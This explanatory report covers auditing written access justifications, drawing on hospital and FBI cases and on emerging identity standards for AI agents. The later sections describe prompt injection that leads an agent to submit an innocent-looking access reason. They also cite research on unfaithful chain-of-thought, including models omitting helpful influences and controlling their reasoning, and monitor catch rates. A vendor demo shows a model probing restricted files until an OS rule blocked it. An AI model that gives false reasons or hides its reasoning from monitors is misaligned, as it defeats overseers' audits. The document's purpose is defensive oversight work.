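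I would not read the 94% as the share of accesses with a good reason. An earlier access is a weak explanation, since an employee who snoops once then has an explanation for snooping again. The groups also come from the access log, so colleagues who habitually open records they don't need could explain one another's accesses.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested for false explanations by mixing the real log with invented accesses that paired employees and patients at random, then measuring what share of the explained accesses were real. The share was about 93% when they used appointments, visits and documents with their preferred grouping. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology data explained many more of the real accesses, but the share fell to 66%.

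Random pairs are also easier to reject than real snooping. Only about 3 in 10,000 possible employee-patient pairs appeared in the log, so a random employee rarely has any link to a random patient. Snoopers choose whom to look up, as did the hospital employees the paper mentions who opened Britney Spears's record in 2008. A nurse curious about a colleague on the same ward would probably have a path to that colleague's record. The study included no known cases of snooping, and the researchers could not systematically verify the groups because the data was anonymised.

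An access with no explanation isn't necessarily improper either. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital, and the database did not record which patients they had treated. If 6% of the week's accesses stayed unexplained, a compliance office would have about 270,000 to review.

The follow-up work comes from the same people, so it is not independent replication. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses as a further link and removed the explained accesses from the list that a compliance officer reviews. On a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), Fabbri advertises that the commercial version filters out 95–99% of accesses. This is a developer's claim about how many accesses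 the tool removes from review, not how much misuse it finds. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) lists a lack of validated metrics among the gaps in early research on auditing hospital access.

A company could run the same kind of query on the training store. For each write, the query would look for a path from the changed file to the ticket that reports it as damaged, then to the team assigned to the ticket, and then to the agent that works for that team. Investigators could start with the writes that have no such path. But the company should also keep reviewing random samples of the writes that do, because otherwise reviewers will never see a misuse that has a plausible ticket.

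### When emergencies become routine

Many hospitals add an override, similar to the break-glass access described earlier, for situations that their access rules did not anticipate. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides, and found that the overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

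This hospital system's experience shows how an emergency reason can lose its value as evidence. If an override accompanies a large share of ordinary work, "emergency" passes the existence test on every entry but gives a reviewer almost no information. One system's experience from two decades ago can't establish how often staff elsewhere override the rules.

Frequent overrides can result from normal rules that are too narrow for the work, so they are not in themselves evidence of snooping. An auditor can look for patterns to separate the two. If nurses on one ward override the rules every day for the same type of patient, their role probably lacks a privilege it should have. Once the hospital corrects the role, the remaining overrides are fewer and more worth reading. Similarly, if an on-call agent with break-glass access to the training store made forty overrides in a month with two recorded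 incidents, that would suggest reviewing its ordinary privileges before reading the explanations.

### The FBI's reasons for searching Americans' communications

Outsiders have checked written reasons on a large scale in American surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. The collection includes messages to and from Americans. The FBI can search its share of the material for an American's name, phone number or email address, a search officially called a *US person query*.

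Each search must meet a three-part standard. The employee must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make the search likely to find some, and must choose terms that don't pull in too much else. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the FBI, part of the Department of Justice (DOJ), came to record reasons for these searches:

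- In 2018 the court that supervises the programme found that the FBI did not adequately document its reasons. The CIA and the National Security Agency already required written ones.
- From 2019, employees had to give a reason before they could view the results, by typing it or by picking one from a menu.
- From autumn 2021, they had to type the specific facts behind each search.
- From September 2023, they had to do so before running the search.
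- In April 2024, Congress made the written reason a legal requirement. It also required a supervisor's or lawyer's approval beforehand, with an exception for threats to life, and a DOJ audit of every search that the FBI labels as a US person query.

The menu did not work well. The violations that the DOJ reported in 2020 and 2021 included a batch of searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 the court doubted that choosing a ready-made reason met the requirement for a written statement of facts. Some employees had also run searches first and then found ways to view the results without entering any reason, a gap that the 2023 change closed.

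Lawyers in the DOJ's National Security Division carry out the audit. Each week they receive the FBI's search logs, ask for supporting documents, and question employees where necessary. They have no direct access to the search systems. The FBI's internal auditors check the same searches against a checklist. Several of its items are agreement tests that software could largely perform, such as whether the approver had the authority to approve and whether the search terms match the approved ones. Judging whether the facts justified the search is a question of sufficiency, and requires someone who knows the law and can read the reason.

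In the year from 20 April 2024, the lawyers reviewed about 9,089 US person queries and found 127 that broke the rules:

| Fault | Searches | Test that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 | Agreement |
| Search broader than the approved or permitted one | 13 | Agreement |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 | Sufficiency |
| Inadequate written statement | 3 | Existence, in effect |
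| No lawyer's approval | 49 | None; a fault in the approval |
| Sensitive search without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 | None; a fault in the approval |

Searching for a mistyped phone number counts as a violation because the facts in the written reason are about a different number. Only 18 searches, or 0.2%, had a written reason that gave insufficient facts.

None of the 127 was a finding that an employee had lied about a motive. The lawyers can find a wrong purpose when it is visible. In a separate review of searches labelled as foreign, they objected to 43 that one employee had run to gather spam and mark it as irrelevant, which was not a permitted purpose at the time. They would find it much harder to catch an employee who looked up a neighbour for personal reasons but cited a real investigation involving that neighbour.

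The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' verdicts and did not reassess individual searches, so the figures depend on one division's reading of the recorded reasons. That division is independent of the FBI but belongs to the same department.

### What changed when reasons became compulsory

The lawyers found that about 9.4% of the searches they reviewed from 2021 failed the three-part standard, compared with 3.1% for 2022 and under 1% for the year from April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agrees with the lawyers that typing reasons probably helped by making employees think about the standard before each search, but considers it impossible to determine how much.

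Too much else changed at the same time. In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its systems to exclude Section 702 data unless the employee chose to include it, which ended most accidental searches. From June 2021, batches of 100 or more searches needed a lawyer's approval. New guidance and training followed, and in June 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for careless searches.

The searches also changed. The FBI ran about 2.96 million US person queries in the year to November 2021, many of them in batches for a single hacking investigation. It ran 119,383 the next year and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The count then rose to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The few thousand that remain are searches for which someone was willing to fill in a form and get a lawyer's approval. They would probably contain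 fewer errors than the earlier ones even if writing a reason did not affect anyone's thinking.

Newsday reported that an official account attributed the fall in numbers largely to tighter rules, including the compulsory justification. But the supervising court compared three months on either side of the 2021 changes and saw no apparent cause for the first and largest fall other than the new default setting. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that nobody at the FBI, the National Security Division or its own office had analysed the causes of the overall decline.

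Mandatory approval for every US person query can't account for most of the fall in the error rate, because it began only in April 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate*, more than 99% of the searches it reviewed from 2023 already met the standard. Typed reasons, the default setting, batch approvals, training and penalties all remain possible causes.

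The FBI's internal auditors measured a similar improvement. In their samples, 82% of searches met the standard in the year to March 2021, and 96% did so between July 2021 and March 2022. They designed the second audit to test the default setting, the batch approvals and the training. Typed reasons were introduced partway through that audit's period.

A comparison between offices would be more informative than the national trend. Since June 2023, at least one mid-sized FBI office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including searches about foreigners, which need neither at other offices. Comparing error rates for searches about foreigners would at least separate the combined effect of the two requirements from the effect of the nationwide changes. A company could better isolate the effect of written reasons by requiring them from a randomly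 chosen half of its teams six months before the rest.

### Searches with no reason to check

*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9%, but only for searches that the FBI had identified as US person queries and the DOJ had reviewed. If an employee labels an American's email address as foreign, the system does not require a written reason and the search is not counted in that rate. DOJ lawyers checked samples of searches labelled as foreign and found 66 such errors, about 0.6% of those they reviewed. One employee using outdated guidance made 37 of them.

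A larger gap came to light in August 2024. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let employees pick out the people in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. The lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search. The system had not logged those searches or asked for reasons, so nobody could check them later. The lawyers thought most would probably have met the standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search, but they had the FBI switch the filter off until it recorded searches properly. Just Security argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025, and the overall compliance rate, therefore remain unknown. That seems right to me. However good the audit of recorded reasons was, the 98.6% compliance rate it implies for the year from April 2024 covers only the searches with a record.

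The FBI also keeps no record of refused requests. The Deputy Director at the time turned down a few sensitive searches, two or three in one witness's recollection, but without a record an auditor can't calculate how often a reason failed to persuade the approver. An access-request service for agents should keep refused requests and the reasons the agents gave, since an approver who has never refused a request may not be reading the reasons.

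### Boilerplate and deterrence

People who must give a reason a hundred times a month will find a phrase that works and paste it. The FBI's record gives some support for this. In the years before the 2019 reform, lawyers found employees running large batches of searches under a common justification, such as vetting people for derogatory information, without considering whether it applied to each name. A menu of ready-made reasons then made repetition even easier. Typing a reason takes more effort than picking one from a menu, but not much more if people can paste last week's text.

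Even a false reason limits what its author can do without contradicting it, provided that it is specific. "Needed for work" is compatible with anything the agent might do afterwards. Anyone using "Rebuild damaged index files, TRAIN-418" as a pretext has to find a real ticket about the right store and then keep to the files it lists, which leaves much less room for misuse. Such a pretext restricts reading data less, because a repair may give someone grounds to open many files.

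A reason written beforehand is also still available after the requester has forgotten it. Auditors often ask FBI employees about searches they ran weeks or months earlier. Employees may no longer remember why they ran searches about foreigners, which need no written reason. The record can also protect honest employees. At the office that requires a reason for every search, staff told the Inspector General's reviewers that they appreciated having the documentation, and the lawyers did not find the extra work unreasonable.

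It is harder to establish whether compulsory reasons deter misuse, since a search that nobody ran leaves no record. Penalties are rare. The FBI decided more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for suspected intentional or reckless misconduct. Employees still seem to worry about being penalised. Witnesses had heard colleagues call the consequences "FISA jail", and some thought that others were skipping legitimate searches because of the forms and audits. No employee who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves, so the evidence is second-hand. If the witnesses are right, the requirement deters some useful searches as well as improper ones.

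Requiring a written reason can also lead people with nothing to hide to avoid the form if it is tedious. In one of the six negligence cases, an employee labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason, although the search itself met the standard. In a company, an engineer might avoid the form by asking for a standing privilege or by running the job through a shared account, and either would leave worse records than a vague reason. Deterrence also depends on the author having something to lose. An engineer like Reyes clearly does, but it is much less clear that research-agent-07 does.

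A company can test whether its recorded reasons are specific to the requests they accompany. It could take 200 past requests, randomly swap the reasons for half of them within the same team, and ask reviewers which reasons match the access requested. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the reasons are boilerplate, even if the software strictly requires them. If the reviewers spot most of the swaps, the reasons at least distinguish one request from another, and an auditor can compare their details with the tickets and the storage log.

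## When an automated agent makes the request, whose request is it?

All the checks so far depend on the name in the requester field. For request 5531 that name was research-agent-07, and nobody had reason to doubt it because the agent had its own account. Many agents don't have their own accounts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff post about agents' identities, reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own personal and company credentials. The log then contains a valid account name that belongs to somebody other than the agent.

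### Borrowed accounts and copied keys

Suppose L. Okafor, the engineer who runs research-agent-07, also has a coding agent on her laptop that works under her own login. At 15:20 the coding agent deletes a folder on the training store. The storage service logs a deletion by l.okafor from her laptop's address, as it would if she had typed the command, so neither she nor her employer can prove whether she did. NIST warns that this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action even if they deny it. The agent can also do everything her account can do, even when its task needs less access.

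A *service account* belongs to a program, not a person. If twelve agents share one, the log shows only that one of the twelve made the deletion, and the auditor needs source addresses or the harnesses' own logs to tell which. Sharing also distorts the record of privileges, because the account must hold every privilege that any of the twelve needs. If only one agent needs to start training runs, the other eleven may be able to start them too, although no grant mentions them. *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), from Okta, which sells identity software, describes how teams get into this position without choosing it. Somebody gives the agent a service account or a shared key, the demonstration runs well, and the project ships.

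An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests, and a service accepts it from anyone who has it. NIST's post notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It rejects static keys for agents because they don't identify who is using them and tend to last a long time. Instead, it calls for each agent to have a short-lived credential that ties its name to a cryptographic key. In the stronger formats it describes, the agent must prove that it holds the private half of that key, so a thief who copies only the credential from a log cannot use it. The draft also requires that the language model have no access to credentials, because hostile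 text in a file or web page might trick it into revealing them.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can use a person's authority in two ways. In *impersonation*, the agent acts under the person's identity, and only the person appears in the record. In *delegation*, it acts for the person under its own identity, and both appear. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard RFC 8693 by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a procedure that covers both. The agent's software sends a token it already has to an authorisation server, which returns a new one.

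Many tokens consist of *claims*, labelled statements such as who the subject is and when the token expires. Suppose that research-agent-07 rewrites one index file for Okafor at 10:31. The "act" claim, short for actor, makes the difference:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the token ("sub") | l.okafor | l.okafor |
| Actor ("act") | No such claim | research-agent-07 |
| Entry in the storage log | l.okafor; write; eu-0412; success; 10:31 | l.okafor, through research-agent-07; write; eu-0412; success; 10:31 |
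| What the entry establishes | Someone or something with Okafor's authority wrote the file | research-agent-07 wrote the file with Okafor's authority |

According to Token Protocol Explorer, a site that illustrates these exchanges, an impersonation token is indistinguishable from one the user obtained herself. The authorisation server may still be able to identify the software that requested it. If the server logs each issued token's identifier, and the storage service logs the same identifier with each write, an auditor can match the two and find the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues already favour logging token identifiers or hashes, because a full token could be stolen from the log.

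RFC 8693 also defines a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party that may act for the subject. If Okafor's token lists research-agent-07 there, the server can check before the exchange that the agent may act for her. The claim doesn't show what she wanted the agent to do.

A storage service that predates agents may copy only the subject into its log, which makes a delegated write look just like an impersonated one. The agent's name may also be in an unexpected claim. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", the claim for the software that obtained the token, while Okta's demonstration uses a claim named "cid". An auditor who searched only for "act" could wrongly conclude that no agent had acted on anyone's behalf. McGuinness (2026) argues in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across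 token formats, or to classify what type of entity the actor is.

Even a perfect delegation record shows only whose authority the agent used. If research-agent-07 is working for Okafor and follows instructions hidden in a file to overwrite an index, the store will log Okafor as the subject and the agent as the actor. Both names are correct, even though she never asked for the overwrite.

Request 5531 also began with the agent, which found the damaged files itself. A member of the data team wrote the ticket, Reyes approved the request and Okafor answers for the agent, but nobody told it to ask for access.

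Kasselman and colleagues allow for an agent that obtains a token on its own behalf, with no user behind it. That description fits this case, so the request is the agent's own. If a company requires a person's name in the subject field, its systems are more likely to fill in Okafor's, which would make a request she may never have seen look like hers. Her name belongs in a separate field that identifies her as the agent's owner.

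### From a person to an agent to a subagent

Agents often start other agents, called *subagents*, to do part of a task. Suppose Okafor tells research-agent-07 to rebuild the European index files, and the agent starts index-worker-3 to repair the file eu-0412. If every step preserves the record, the subagent's token contains something like this:

```
{
  "sub": "l.okafor",
  "scope": "write train-store-3/eu-index/eu-0412",
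  "act": {
    "sub": "index-worker-3",
    "act": { "sub": "research-agent-07" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim holds the current actor, and the one nested inside it holds the actor before. Reading from the inside out, Okafor authorised research-agent-07, which passed part of that authority to index-worker-3. Each step offers a chance to lose the originator, an agent or the limits on what the work covers:

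| Step | What should happen | How the record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor gives the instruction | She signs in and approves a token for the agent | The agent obtains a token on its own behalf, and her name survives only in the harness's log |
| The agent works out what access it needs | It requests write access to one folder | It requests the whole store, so the token no longer reflects her instruction |
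| The agent starts index-worker-3 | The subagent exchanges the token for a narrower one in its own name | The agent hands over its own token, so the subagent is invisible and has the agent's full scope |
| The subagent calls a repair tool | The tool exchanges the token for one that the store accepts | The tool uses its own service account, and the store logs neither Okafor nor the agents |
| The store performs the write | It logs the subject, every actor and the file | It logs only the subject |

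The second step has no standard record. Okafor writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent's software has to turn it into a list of resources and permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but their draft does not cover the method. To judge whether "rebuild the European index files" justified the resources and permissions on the list, an auditor needs the original instruction, which an access log rarely contains.

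At the third and fourth steps, software can avoid passing the same token along. Kasselman and colleagues consider it bad practice for a tool to forward an agent's access token to the service behind it, since anyone who steals the token there can use it elsewhere. They recommend *transaction tokens* for calls among the small services that make up an agent or tool. Each token applies to one transaction and includes details such as the transaction's identifier and the caller's address. It stops working if someone changes the transaction's details, and it can't start a new transaction. With a transaction token for eu-0412, a compromised component could not switch to another file, and every component could log the same identifier.

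Nested actors are imperfect evidence of which agents took part in a request. According to an IETF draft on actor chains, RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as informational only and does not define how to preserve or validate a delegation path across several exchanges. If the authorisation server drops research-agent-07 at the second exchange, the resulting token is still well formed and shows index-worker-3 acting for Okafor. The token would be the same if Okafor had started the subagent herself. An agent that exchanges its own token twice, perhaps to narrow what it allows, may also appear twice in the nest, so the number of nested names may exceed the number of agents.

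The actor-chain draft proposes six profiles to close this gap. As their names indicate, they differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees (all of it, a subset or only the actor) and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Full disclosure is best for an auditor, but it can reveal a company's internal structure to every service its agents contact. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) considers existing mechanisms inadequate when agents pass on authority recursively, because those mechanisms were designed for one organisation and a few steps.

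A company can test its own chains without waiting for these drafts by starting a harmless task through a known person, agent and subagent, then checking which of their names appear in the storage log. For ordinary work, an auditor can list the subagents that the harness started and look for a matching token exchange for each at the authorisation server. If a subagent accessed the store without one, it was probably using another principal's token.

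### What identifies an agent to an auditor

The name research-agent-07 is enough to find an account. To establish which AI system held its privileges, an auditor needs at least six items:

| Item | Question it answers | Example for 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Which running copy acted? | Run 0609-0857 |
| Model version | Which model chose the actions? | Internal model, build 41 |
| Harness version | Which software passed on its calls and enforced its limits? | Harness 3.2 |
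| Tool set | What could it call? | File reader, index builder, storage client |
| Owner | Who answers for it? | L. Okafor |
| Task | What was it doing? | Preparing an evaluation; TRAIN-418 |

These items change at different rates. The owner may stay the same for a year and the harness for a month, while the instance and the task can change within the hour. It makes sense to keep the items that change slowly in a dated register and the others in each log entry.

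Zhao shows how to use such items to check whether a deployed agent is the one its company documented. The auditor takes the identifiers of the model, the tool descriptions and each control (such as an approval gate) from the record of a run and compares them with the versions in force. A match on the model alone isn't enough, because the same model with a new tool can do things that nobody considered when they approved the old combination.

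The lists that vendors propose cover only parts of this. SC Media, drawing on statements by the identity-governance company Saviynt, recommends registering an agent's identifier, model, hosting environment, purpose and accountable owner. It also recommends naming a successor, so that the agent still has an owner if the first one resigns. The list leaves out the harness version. Spruce Systems (2026), in a comment to NIST, proposes tying an agent's identity to the environment in which it runs, much as companies already do for containers, which are isolated packages for running software. This helps to identify the instance, but it doesn't identify the model if the environment reaches the model over a network.

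### One name for a changed system

Suppose the research team gives research-agent-07 a new model on 12 June and a bulk-restore tool on 15 June, but leaves its account, role and credential unchanged. The agent that made the unexplained write on 17 June would then be a different system from the one whose request Reyes approved on 9 June, although both appear in every log under the same name. An employee can also keep an account after changing jobs, but the same person still has the password.

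Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, and say that audit records rely on its staying stable for the lifetime of the identity. The identifiers they favour come from an IETF working group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). A *workload* is running software with a particular job, and the SPIFFE identifiers that many companies already use are one form of WIMSE identifier. For the research agent it might be:

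spiffe://lab.example/research/agent-07

A stable name keeps an agent's history in one place, which an auditor needs. Putting the model version in the name would reveal every change, but each update would then create a new principal, and somebody would have to reassign every grant to it. Keeping the name and recording the version beside it is simpler.

A company can also check the system whenever it renews the agent's credential. In SPIFFE, a provisioning component gathers information about the workload and its surroundings and verifies it against local policy before issuing the credential. Kasselman and colleagues call this check *posture assessment* and list software integrity measurements and configuration state among its possible inputs. If credentials last an hour and the policy requires the approved model and tools, the agent with the new tool would fail at its next renewal. But the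 draft doesn't require any particular check, so a valid credential doesn't prove that anybody compared the agent's tools with the approved ones.

Companies should not reuse names either. If a team retires research-agent-07 in July and gives the name to an unrelated agent in August, a search of the logs for that name will mix the two agents' records. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an author at the AI developer Anthropic, proposes opaque identifiers that a platform never reassigns.

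One name can also cover several copies. The September 2025 version of *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, by Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, defined a workload as a running instance of software. By the March 2026 version, the definition had changed to software that executes for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". Under the newer wording, fifty copies of an agent can properly share one identity. An auditor who finds two conflicting writes under that identity needs an instance number to tell whether the same copy made both.

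### Short-lived agents in registers for staff

Organisations built their account registers around employees, who typically stay for months or years. Lombardo writes in *Assembly Required* that most agent instances last seconds or minutes, and that they start, multiply and stop as the work demands.

A register built from periodic snapshots can miss nearly all of an agent's short-lived subagents. Suppose an agent starts 200 subagents a day, spread evenly, and each runs for four minutes. Together they run for 800 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so on average about 0.56 subagents are running at any moment. An export of active identities at midnight would usually contain one subagent or none, and June's 30 exports would contain about 17 of the month's 6,000 subagents. The rest could have held write access without appearing in any snapshot.

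Access reviews fail for short-lived subagents, because a manager who reviews accounts in September can't usefully remove access from subagents that stopped in June. It would be better to review the template they start from, the most access it allows, and which agents and people may use it. The register of agents also needs to keep each subagent's entry after it stops, including its parent and its start and end times. Otherwise, people reading an old log can't tell which subagent a name refers to.

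SCIM, a standard that Booth and colleagues list as a candidate for NIST's project on agent identity, automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across systems. Manual entry is too slow to be practical for registering a subagent that runs for four minutes, so this automation can help. Organisations still have to decide whether to give each subagent a full identity or only an instance number under its parent's name. A subagent with different privileges from its parent needs its own identity, because otherwise no grant can be specific to it.

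### What NIST and the IETF are drafting

Booth and colleagues limit their proposed project to agents inside enterprises, where a company controls both the agent and the systems it reaches. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They ask, among other things, how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation that the person can't deny. They took comments until 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session description from the Identiverse conference.

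The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the NIST center in charge, has since released a summary of the comments. It now accepts feedback continuously, and the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists a draft project description among future steps. NIST therefore has no finished guidance against which to audit an agent's identity. In a post that draws on the comments, NIST staff say that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and privileges, bound to the user or system that operates them, and that OAuth and SPIFFE are a good starting point.

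The IETF has a more specific text. Kasselman and colleagues published their third revision in July 2026 as a personal draft, and its status page shows that the WIMSE group then adopted it and replaced it in September with a working-group draft, entitled *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS). Adoption means that the group has taken the work on, and the text can still change. The July version sets out a minimum for each audit record, which would look like this for the research agent's write at 09:14:

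| Required field | Value |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | research-agent-07 |
| Delegated subject, when present | None |
| Resource or tool | train-store-3 |
| Action requested and decision | Write; allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | 09:14; 5531 |
| Posture or risk state that influenced the decision | Approved configuration |
| Removal or reduction of access, with its cause | None |

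This is better than many existing logs, mainly because it separates the agent from the person and includes an identifier that links records. But it has no field for the file, so an auditor could not check whether the agent changed the index files listed in TRAIN-418 or something else. Zhao criticises this kind of omission in the September draft.

The seven required fields also omit the stated reason, the approver, the model version and the parent of a subagent. The draft uses "must" for those seven fields, but says only that operators "should" be able to reconstruct a task's whole chain, including delegated authority and intermediate calls. In IETF drafts, "should" allows exceptions for good reason. A company could therefore comply with the draft without recording which agent started index-worker-3.

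Other authors are trying to fill these gaps. A separate IETF draft criticises Kasselman and colleagues for defining no signed record of the authorisation decision and leaving its format to each implementer. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, complain that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events. In May 2026 they proposed a new IETF working group on tracing agents' delegation, as a mailing-list message from Sweeney (2026) records. Lombardo mentions another proposal, *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, which would use the "act" claim for the agent and add another claim for the constraints on its work. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the number of proposals is evidence of interest but not of agreement.

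Researchers made the case for such records before the standards groups took it up. Zhao cites a 2025 position paper by South, Marro and colleagues, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, which argues that others should be able to verify who authorised an agent to act. A storage service can do this itself by checking a signed token from the company's authorisation server, but if it receives only a line of text that reads "on behalf of Okafor", it has to trust the harness that sent it. Even a signed token cannot show whether Okafor understood what she authorised.

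### Do agents need an identity type of their own?

Lombardo, who works at Amazon Web Services and helped write the AIMS text, sees agents as workloads. He thinks the standards for identifying programs and delegating authority already exist but lack guidance on how they fit together, which he calls an "assembly gap". He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' programs connect with short-lived credentials instead of static keys. However, some of the standards are still unfinished. Minutes of the WIMSE group's July 2026 meeting, published by the IETF, show that the draft defining its credentials had received a lot of feedback and that its authors hoped to finish before the next meeting.

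Okta reaches a similar conclusion about commercial tools. It argues that temporary access, session recording and least privilege work for agents too, as long as the record treats the principal as a human-agent pair. Its evidence is a demonstration in which a security analyst sent an agent to investigate a server. The agent had no standing credentials, and getting from the analyst's browser to a session on the server took 37 seconds. Seven linked log events covered the session, and one field in them combined the team that owned the agent, the policy context and the analyst's email address.

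The most persuasive part of the demonstration is a request to analyse a map of a program's memory. The model had reliably refused, on its own judgement, to read a password file, but after a few attempts it agreed to try the memory map. A rule in the server's operating system blocked the command, which supports Okta's claim that ordinary access controls still work when the agent's judgement fails.

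However, this is one demonstration in the vendor's own lab, with a person present at the start. The pair of identities is a poor fit for an agent like research-agent-07 when it acts on its own initiative, and the account doesn't cover subagents. Okta also argues that the login system and the privileged-access system should belong to one platform, and it sells both. A single log makes entries easier to join, but it means one vendor's software writes both records. That is a drawback for an auditor who wants records from two separate sources, to check for contradictions.

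An SC Media article argues, by contrast, that agents should be a distinct type of identity, each with a human owner and a record from creation to retirement, including who approved the retirement and what access the company removed. According to the article, the governance used for staff or existing non-human accounts is not enough, because people can create agents in seconds and agents can run unsupervised indefinitely and change their connections quickly. Saviynt, whose executives supply most of the argument, sells software for this purpose. The article does not measure how much better companies do with a separate identity type for agents.

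The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a draft from the technology company Huawei, want independent identities for agents but propose to build them with the same WIMSE mechanisms that Lombardo favours. Both vendors want a named person in the record. The remaining question is mostly about registers. An auditor can test it by asking a company for a list of every agent that could write to train-store-3 at noon on 9 June, with each agent's owner, model version and tools. If the company can produce that list by adding a few columns to its ordinary table of service accounts, a new identity type would add little.

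The company needs a reliable mark that an account belongs to an agent. Without one, its software can't stop an agent from counting as one of two required people, and nobody can compile the list. The mark also has to carry over when the agent contacts another system, so a column in one company's table isn't enough. McGuinness's draft addresses that problem by classifying actors within the token, but a storage service would have to support the classification before its log could show that the requester was an agent.

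## Can an agent's stated reason, or a person's approval of it, be relied on?

If the log correctly identifies research-agent-07 as an agent, a reader of request 5531 knows that a language model generated the reason, "rebuild damaged index files". A person's written reason has value partly because the person has to support it with facts. FBI employees had to find those facts before they searched, and an auditor could question them about the facts months later. An agent can give a reason without first finding facts, and an auditor cannot question it later in the same way.

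A person with a weak need for access tends to give a vague reason, because inventing details takes effort, so a reviewer can treat vagueness as a warning. But an agent can write a specific, fluent reason for any request with almost no effort, even for access it doesn't need, so the ticket behind the reason is better evidence than the wording.

The reason may also come from an instruction that an outsider planted in something the agent read. For example, an outsider might add an instruction to a file on the training store to copy all index files to a second location. The agent might then request access "to back up index files". The approver would see an ordinary reason, and the request record would not show that it came from the file rather than from Okafor, the agent's owner.

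An engineer who invents a reason risks her job. A company can retrain an agent or switch it off, but there is little basis for assuming that this prospect makes the agent's reasons more honest. Okafor is accountable for the agent, though she may never have seen the reason it submitted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that the system that acted may also generate the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify the action, which can look like three separate pieces of evidence in a log even though they share one source.

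### Does stated reasoning reflect what drove the behaviour?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. If chains of thought were reliably faithful, an auditor could check an agent's justification against them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer, using six kinds of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its stated reasoning mentioned the hint. Models trained to reason mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

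Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If access requests follow the same pattern, an agent's stated reason is least likely to include an influence that helped it towards its goal.

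Training may explain part of the problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that developers reward models for giving reasons that satisfy human evaluators, so models get better at producing acceptable explanations, whether or not these match what happened inside the model. Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that a configuration error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. It also reports that OpenAI's Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its chain of thought, and substantially better at completing tasks without one.

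*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model that can't solve a problem in one step has to use its written working, which makes the working harder to fake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this dependence by inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring whether the rest of the output follows them. The main result, given in its subtitle, is that task difficulty shapes the causal role of the reasoning.

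A one-line reason for routine access is at the easy end of that range. The agent can repair an index without accurately explaining why it wanted write access, so the evidence for faithfulness on hard problems offers little reassurance here. The agent also writes the justification separately from its chain of thought, for an approver to read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies a similar gap, between models' thinking and their answers.

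Unfaithful reasoning can still help an investigator. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found that monitors caught an average of 80% of the behaviour they were looking for when they could read an agent's reasoning, compared with 52% when they could not. An auditor should therefore keep the reasoning and search it for signs of a bad purpose. Reasoning that describes a good purpose is much weaker evidence, because models in the hint experiments often failed to mention a real influence.

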